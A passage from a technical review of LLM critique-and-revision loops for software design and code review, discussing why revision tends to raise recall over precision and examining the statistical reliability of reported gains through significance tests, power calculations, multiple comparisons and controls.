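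The median review took 0.41 hours with the tool, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 hours in the two control groups without it. The average time with the tool was 17% lower than in one control group and 29% lower than in the other. The averages are less reliable, because the two control groups should have been alike but differed by 16%. For changes of 201 to 500 lines, reviews with the tool took twice as long as in one control group and 8% less time than in the other.

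The trial did not count the faults the tool found or its false reports. Reviews may have become faster because the tool had already dealt with the routine problems, or because reviewers trusted it and looked less carefully. The trial also used an early version in which GPT-4o read each change once. In the version Khare and colleagues describe as current, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reconsiders its comments before posting them, a step the trial did not test.

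To reduce noise for readers, the tool discards comments to which the model assigns low confidence and merges comments about the same line. This suggests that its builders saw noise as a problem.

### Why revision might favour recall

The tilt towards recall arises partly because many drafts have more missing than surplus elements, and many critics have instructions to look for gaps. Three other explanations concern how models judge a draft.

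#### Omissions may be easier to see

A critic that checks the draft against each requirement will find the gaps, but to find a surplus element it has to show that no requirement, stated or implied, calls for it. If the critic also wrote the draft, it may keep the element for the same reason it included it.

MCeT offers the most direct evidence, since 86% of the complaints from its check of requirements were real, compared with 50% from its check of elements. The paper's introductory example, a diagram with an error message that the requirements never mention, is consistent with this and illustrates a fault that the tool can miss.

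But the comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because both checks look for missing and inaccurate content. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the false complaints to missing context, which is a different problem from judging whether something is surplus. The gap could also arise if the critic were equally good at both checks but faults were more common in the requirements than in the elements. Suppose it catches 80% of faults and wrongly objects to 10% of correct items. If half of the requirements are badly represented but only a tenth of the elements are wrong, 89% of its complaints about requirements will be valid, compared with 47% of its complaints about elements. These rates are invented, but they give results close to the published figures without assuming that either check is harder.

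Some kinds of excess are also easy to see. One of DeputyDev's published comments flags a duplicated method, and MoRe's rules catch duplicate relationships. Elements that look sensible but that nobody asked for are harder to spot. A fairer test would plant equal numbers of missing and surplus elements in the same diagrams and count how many of each the critic found. For now, the only direct support for this explanation comes from one tool whose checks were built for another purpose.

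#### Models may favour their own output

There is good evidence that models overlook errors in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how much less often models corrected an error in their own output than the same error in a user's message. This shortfall, which the paper calls a blind spot, was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89.3%. This suggests that the models could recognise the errors but usually didn't check for them.

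It is less clear that this blind spot affects revision loops. In the blind-spot tests, the error is in an answer that the model is still writing. In most loops, the draft returns to the model in a new prompt, which is closer to the condition in which models did better. Abdulkarim and colleagues also described the draft as a helpful colleague's work.

However, one experiment found no sign that models protect their own writing. In *More is More*, a study of whether models prefer adding to removing, three models had to improve a summary they had written, which the prompt described as either their own or someone else's. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened 98% of the summaries labelled as its own and 62% of those labelled as someone else's. Mistral 7B also shortened summaries more often when they were labelled as its own (41% against 25%), and the label made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Length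 is only a crude measure of how critical a model is of its work.

Tao and colleagues found that models changed their own earlier answers less often than answers from other models. A simpler explanation than favouritism is that a model often gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, so it tends to agree with its first answer whether or not it recognises it as its own. This may be a more serious problem for designs than favouritism, because a model that misread a requirement when drafting can misread it the same way when reviewing, even if the draft is labelled as someone else's.

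Either way, a model reluctant to question the draft would leave surplus elements in place, but it could still add new ones, since an addition doesn't contradict anything already there. This would favour recall, but whether it happens in designs is conjecture, because none of these experiments separates additions to a design from deletions.

#### Models may prefer to add

*More is More* gives direct evidence of a preference for adding, though mostly on toy problems with models from 2024 or earlier. When models could turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5% of its correct answers. The preference depends on the model as well as the task. With the Lego towers, Claude always added a brick, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time.

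The test most like an open-ended revision prompt asked for any changes needed to improve a soup, given a list of its ingredients:

| Ingredients in the soup | Claude only added | Claude only removed | Claude did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| 50 | 3% | 11% | 87% |

The additions weren't necessarily mistakes, since a soup of five ingredients may well need more and there is no reference recipe. It is harder to explain why models almost never removed an ingredient from a soup that already had 30. If they treat diagrams the same way, an open-ended request to improve one would mostly lead them to add elements until the diagram became absurdly crowded.

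Models readily removed things when the fault was obvious. Given a ham and cheese sandwich that also contained banana, chocolate or pineapple, Llama 3.1 70B always removed the odd ingredient and changed nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 72% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the ingredient. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always removed something too, but it often also added a new ingredient. This suggests that the preference for adding matters most when the model has not found a fault. If so, the preference is partly a result of models failing to find faults.

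In the study, models revised their own drafts only when writing summaries, and two of the three models mostly made cuts. However, a summary is supposed to be short, while a request for a complete diagram encourages additions.

A published example from DeputyDev shows what this tendency might look like. The tool correctly flagged that the code required at least four products where the requirements specified two. Its suggested correction changed that number but also added a maximum of 12, which its comment did not mention. The requirements may have included that limit, and one example proves little. If they did not, the maximum is the kind of unrequested addition that would lower a design's precision.

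## When a measured gain is statistically reliable

Most of the gains in design experiments are measured on small sets of problems, such as eight state machines, 30 class diagrams or 20 network procedures. An average over so few problems can rise by luck, because the model may write better designs on one run than on another, or the researchers may happen to choose problems that suit the loop. A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability that luck would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured if the loop had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

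A significance test accounts only for random variation between its observations. If the observations are repeated runs on the same problems, a low p-value suggests that the gain is not due to lucky runs, but the chosen problems may still happen to favor revision. For revision loops, the choice of observations usually matters more than the choice of test.

### Eight problems

Abdulkarim and colleagues raised GPT-4o's recall on state machines with staged rework, but they reported only averages over eight problems and no significance test. The simplest test for such data is the sign test, which counts how many problems' results improved. If the rework had no effect, each problem's result would be as likely to get worse as to improve.

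The chance that all eight would move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.008. If seven improved and one got worse, p would be 0.07, so a single decline is enough to lose significance, however large the other seven gains are.

A paired t-test also uses the size of each gain. GPT-4o's average gain in recall was 0.164, which would be significant if the eight gains had a standard deviation below about 0.20. That is plausible, but the standard deviation can't be calculated from the published averages.

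The eight results are also not fully independent, because four of the problems served as worked examples in the prompts for the others. A lucky choice of examples could have helped several problems at once. Abdulkarim and colleagues also report no repeated runs, although they added randomness to the step that proposes states.

### Five runs against five

*MoRe*, the class-diagram pipeline that mainly raised precision, was tested on more problems and does report statistical tests. For each run, it adds up the matches over all 30 problems before calculating precision, recall and F1. Each run therefore gives one score per metric for each type of element, so the Mann-Whitney test appears to compare two sets of only five scores.

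The published p-values fit this reading. Ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. The most extreme result, in which every score of one method is higher than every score of the other, occurs in two of these, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The results include that value and 0.012, which is roughly what the usual approximation gives for the same complete separation.

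Such a result is good evidence that the gain would recur if someone repeated the experiment on the same 30 problems, but little evidence that it would occur on new ones. Suppose a pipeline gains 0.40 on three problems, because they contain a fault that its rules catch, and loses 0.02 on each of the other 27. The average rises by 0.022. If the runs vary little, the average rises every time and p is 0.008, even though scores fall on 90% of the problems.

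*MoRe* also reports a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the scores to the two methods. Two of the test's p-values, 0.034 and 0.035, don't fit a comparison of five scores with five, where the nearest possible values are 0.032 and 0.040. The test may have used a different unit of analysis, but the paper doesn't specify one.

### Why more runs can't replace more problems

A measured gain varies for two reasons: the loop helps some problems more than others, and the model's output changes from run to run. Let B be the standard deviation of the true gain between problems, and W the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise in the gain on a single problem. With n problems and k runs of each, the standard error of the average gain is

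√(B²/n + W²/(nk))

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. The table uses invented values of B = 0.12 and W = 0.09, which give the gain from a single run a standard deviation of 0.15.

| 30 problems | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run of each | 0.027 |
| Five runs of each, averaged by problem | 0.023 |
| Unlimited runs of each | 0.022 |
| Five runs of each, wrongly counted as 150 problems | 0.012 |
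| Five runs of each, counting only run-to-run noise | 0.007 |

An average gain of 0.03 is 1.3 standard errors using the second row, which is unremarkable, but about four using the last row, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The standard error in the last row is appropriate only for claims about these 30 problems, so a claim about similar problems should use the second row.

The simplest correct method is to average each method's runs on each problem, subtract one average from the other, and test the 30 differences. This can be awkward for rare elements, because precision for inheritance links is undefined when a diagram has none. Researchers can then keep *MoRe*'s pooled scores and resample whole problems. They draw 30 problems at random with replacement, recalculate both methods' scores, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gain varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for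 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Repeated runs add more information on some tasks than on others. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) ran 36 code-editing tasks 13 times for each model and feedback format. The design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance compared with independent observations, ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. Thirteen runs of a task therefore gave as much information as about five independent tasks at the low end of that range and about one at the high end.

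Repeated runs help more when the output varies widely from run to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which more responses per question lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Generated activity diagrams may vary enough to benefit. In the LADEX experiments, Khamsepour and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini at a temperature of zero to minimise randomness, yet its average single-pass recall on the 20 Ciena documents had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points between runs. A single run could easily produce or hide a gain of that size.

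Running several models on the same problem doesn't add independent problems to the sample either. LaVoie and colleagues ran each of 151 requests through four models, and their repair loop eventually satisfied a SysML checker every time. They counted these runs as 604 independent cases and calculated with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. But a request that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. Counting each request once supports a weaker claim, that fewer than 2% of similar requests would fail with at least one of the four models.

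### Using the pairs

When both methods attempt the same problems, a paired test can remove the variation in scores that comes from some problems being harder than others. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across problems, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.72 because hard problems are hard for both. The difference between the two methods' scores on each problem then has a standard deviation of 0.15. To detect a gain of 0.05 with 80% probability, a paired test needs about 71 problems, while an unpaired test needs about 252 for each method.

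Khamsepour and colleagues describe a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, although they could have paired their data because all five methods worked from the same documents. They apparently compared averages from whole runs, pooled across models, so the unit of analysis is again the run.

Pooling also hides which model benefited. On the Ciena documents, replacing the model's structural check with a program raised recall by 50 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and by one point for o4-mini, as measured by the o4-mini matcher. The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.02 for the two models together.

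The published p-values also look wrong for a rank-sum test. When the groups are the same size, a larger effect on the study's measure should give a smaller p-value. But in the comparisons of recall on the PAGED procedures, an effect of 0.75 has a p-value of 0.0002 and an effect of 0.90 has a p-value of 0.0003. The researchers may have run a paired test and described it as unpaired, though this is only a guess. The mismatch casts little doubt on GPT-4.1 Mini's gain of 50 points, but it makes the borderline results hard to interpret.

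### How many problems a study needs

Researchers can calculate the necessary number of problems before an experiment. Let g be the smallest gain they want to detect and s the standard deviation of the paired differences between problems. The approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. For a gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is 7.85 × 9, or about 71.

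| Gain to detect | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 88 | 197 | 349 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 71 | 126 |
| 0.08 | 13 | 28 | 50 |

With a standard deviation of 0.15, a benchmark of 30 problems can therefore detect a gain of about 0.08, and a benchmark of eight problems can detect a gain of at least 0.15. With the values of B and W used earlier, averaging five runs per problem would reduce the number of problems needed from 71 to 51, but no number of runs would reduce it below 46.

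The standard deviation is the hardest part to guess, and a pilot experiment is the best source for it. A value of 0.15 may be too low. When GPT-4o revised 20 business process models, one score rose by 0.84 and the average by 0.05, which implies a standard deviation of at least about 0.19. Lamberti assumed an effect of 0.119 and a standard deviation of 0.309, and calculated that 55 pairs were needed.

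Small studies also overestimate the gains they detect. With 30 problems and a standard deviation of 0.15, an observed gain must exceed about 0.056 to be significant. If the true gain is 0.03, any significant estimate will be at least about 1.9 times the true value. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Card and colleagues (2020), who describe this overestimation in language benchmarks.

### Whether recall rose more than precision

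Suppose a loop raises recall by an average of 0.060 over 30 problems and precision by 0.045, and both gains have a standard deviation of 0.15. The gain in recall is significant (p = 0.04) and the gain in precision is not (p = 0.11). But the two gains differ by only 0.015. If they vary independently from problem to problem, the p-value for that difference is about 0.70, so these results don't show that the loop affects recall and precision differently.

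Researchers can test the difference directly by subtracting the change in precision from the change in recall for each problem, then testing those 30 numbers. If the two changes are uncorrelated, detecting a difference of 0.05 between them takes about 142 problems, twice as many as testing either measure alone. The number is higher still if the changes move in opposite directions, as may happen when the loop mostly adds elements and so gains recall but loses precision.

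*MoRe* reports that its reduction step had a significant effect on precision but not on recall, and this finding has this weakness. The step's instructions make the pattern likely, but separate p-values can't establish it. The same runs could be used to test the difference between the two effects directly, at least for the 30 problems in the benchmark.

A claim that recall stayed the same needs its own evidence, because a non-significant change can mean that the study was too small. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin they consider negligible, such as 0.02, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 0.02 of zero. With 30 problems and a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval extends almost 0.05 either side of the average, so even if the measured change were zero, the study would need more than 150 problems to support the claim.

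### Many tests at once

A study that makes more comparisons is more likely to find a significant difference by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%. In real data on six models from 2023 and 2024, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

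*MoRe*'s ablation has 72 tests of precision and recall (two models, three reduced pipelines, six types of element and two measures), and the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. About 20 of the p-values are below 0.05, while chance alone would produce three or four on average. Most of these effects are therefore probably real, at least on the 30 problems, but nobody can tell which ones are due to chance.

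A Bonferroni correction would not help, because it would lower the threshold to 0.0007, and a comparison of five runs with five can never give a p-value below 0.008. Such a comparison can remain significant after the correction only if the study makes six tests or fewer. More runs or a test based on problems would change this limit, but larger differences between the methods would not.

Khamsepour and colleagues corrected their p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, and it suits an exploratory study with many comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers either Benjamini-Hochberg or the stricter Holm correction. It applies the chosen method to every comparison,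 including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

A study of one loop can avoid most of the multiple-comparisons problem by choosing two main outcomes in advance, overall precision and overall recall. Under Holm's method, the smaller p-value must be below 0.025 to be significant. If it is, the other must be below 0.05. Researchers can then use the scores for each type of element to form hypotheses for later experiments.

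### An equal budget

A statistically significant gain may still come from the extra computation rather than the criticism. A loop with four model calls should be compared with a method that also gets four calls, as when self-repair is tested against generating fresh programs. Researchers also have to decide what to equalise, because a repair prompt includes the draft and the critique and therefore uses more tokens than a fresh request.

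The comparison with a single pass in LADEX lacks this control. When a program checks the structure, the obvious alternative to revision is to discard a broken diagram and draft another until one passes. The study didn't test this, but its figures allow a rough estimate:

| | First drafts that passed | Calls per diagram, redrafting (estimated) | Calls per diagram, revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ciena | 51.0% | 1.96 | 3.77 |
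| GPT-4.1 Mini, PAGED | 76.5% | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek, PAGED | 76.7% | 1.30 | 1.67 |

Like the earlier estimate for the SysML loop, these figures favour redrafting, because they assume that every document has the same chance of success on each attempt. Even so, on the Ciena documents, redrafting could need twice as many calls as estimated and still roughly match the loop. It would also use shorter prompts, with two fresh requests taking about 4,000 input tokens, while the loop used about 15,000 per diagram on those documents.

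When no program can check the designs, the model could choose the best of the baseline's extra drafts, or a simple program could merge them. Merging is a particularly useful comparison for additive revision, because combining two independent drafts also tends to raise recall, without any critique.

LaVoie and colleagues' loop revises only rejected drafts, so acceptance could not fall. A significance test against the first drafts would therefore add little, and comparing the loop with fresh attempts is more informative.

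### A placebo for the critic

Even when budgets are equal, a reviser may improve a design because a second prompt asks for a better one, rather than because of the critique's content. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) used a control for this that design studies could copy.

REFLEX improves short programs that control simulated machines. One task is Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upward. A critic model receives a picture of how the current program behaved and writes a diagnosis, which a second model uses to rewrite the program. Wang compared the full system with three alternatives that had the same budget of model calls. In the first, the critic received a picture that didn't belong to the program, and in the second, it received a blank one. The third had no critic and used the saved calls to write more programs. The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-235B, a 2025 model, for all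 roles.

| Critic's evidence | Average calls to reach the target | Average best score during the search | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picture | 5.5 | −0.285 | −0.135 |
| Wrong picture | 14.7 | −0.427 | −0.143 |
| Blank picture | 9.5 | −0.362 | −0.139 |
| No critic | 10.3 | −0.345 | −0.137 |

The search progressed faster when the critic saw the correct picture than under any other condition. Its average best score was higher in all three comparisons (p = 0.004 to 0.012), and the p-values stay below 0.05 when multiplied by three to correct for the number of comparisons. A critic with a blank picture did about as well as no critic, so the benefit came from what the correct picture showed. But the final score with the correct picture was not significantly higher than without a critic (p = 0.18), and every version reached the target in all ten runs.

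The experiment consisted of ten paired runs of one task, so it has the same limitation as *MoRe*'s tests. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, the full system took a median of 12 or 13 calls to reach the same target, and when limited to 20 calls, it did no better than the version without a critic.

For a class diagram, the equivalent control would be a critique with the usual number of complaints, but about randomly chosen elements. If recall rises as much with this critique as with the real one, the gain comes from the second attempt. Lamberti ran a similar check on feedback that quotes the code to be changed. When the feedback quoted the wrong code, the share of correct edits fell sharply, which shows that the models were following the feedback.

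### A matcher that doesn't reward length

Even a well-designed test can't correct a biased score. Revised designs are often longer than drafts, so a matcher that is lenient toward extra elements will favour the loop on every problem, and testing on more problems will make the false gain more statistically significant.

The algorithmic matcher in LADEX has a weakness of this kind, because it allows several generated nodes to match the same reference node. Suppose eight of a diagram's ten nodes match, for a precision of 0.80, and a revision adds two duplicates of a correct node. If both match, precision rises to 10/12, or 0.83. Under one-to-one matching, it would fall to 8/12, or 0.67. The study doesn't report how often this happened, but its other matcher ranked the methods similarly, so the effect may have been small.

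Researchers can test for this bias by taking a sample of drafts and adding elements that are certainly wrong, such as classes from an unrelated problem. Recall should not change, and precision should fall by an amount they can calculate in advance. They could run a second test with duplicates of correct elements. Lamberti checked a scorer in a similar way, by planting damage in 942 blocks of code that the models were not supposed to change. The scorer detected all 942 and raised no false alarms on the reference solutions.

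When people do the matching, the same person should grade the draft and the revision for each problem without knowing which is which. Shuffling the designs and converting them to one format would make this possible. In the state-machine study, the drafts were code and the revisions were tables, so a grader could easily have told them apart.
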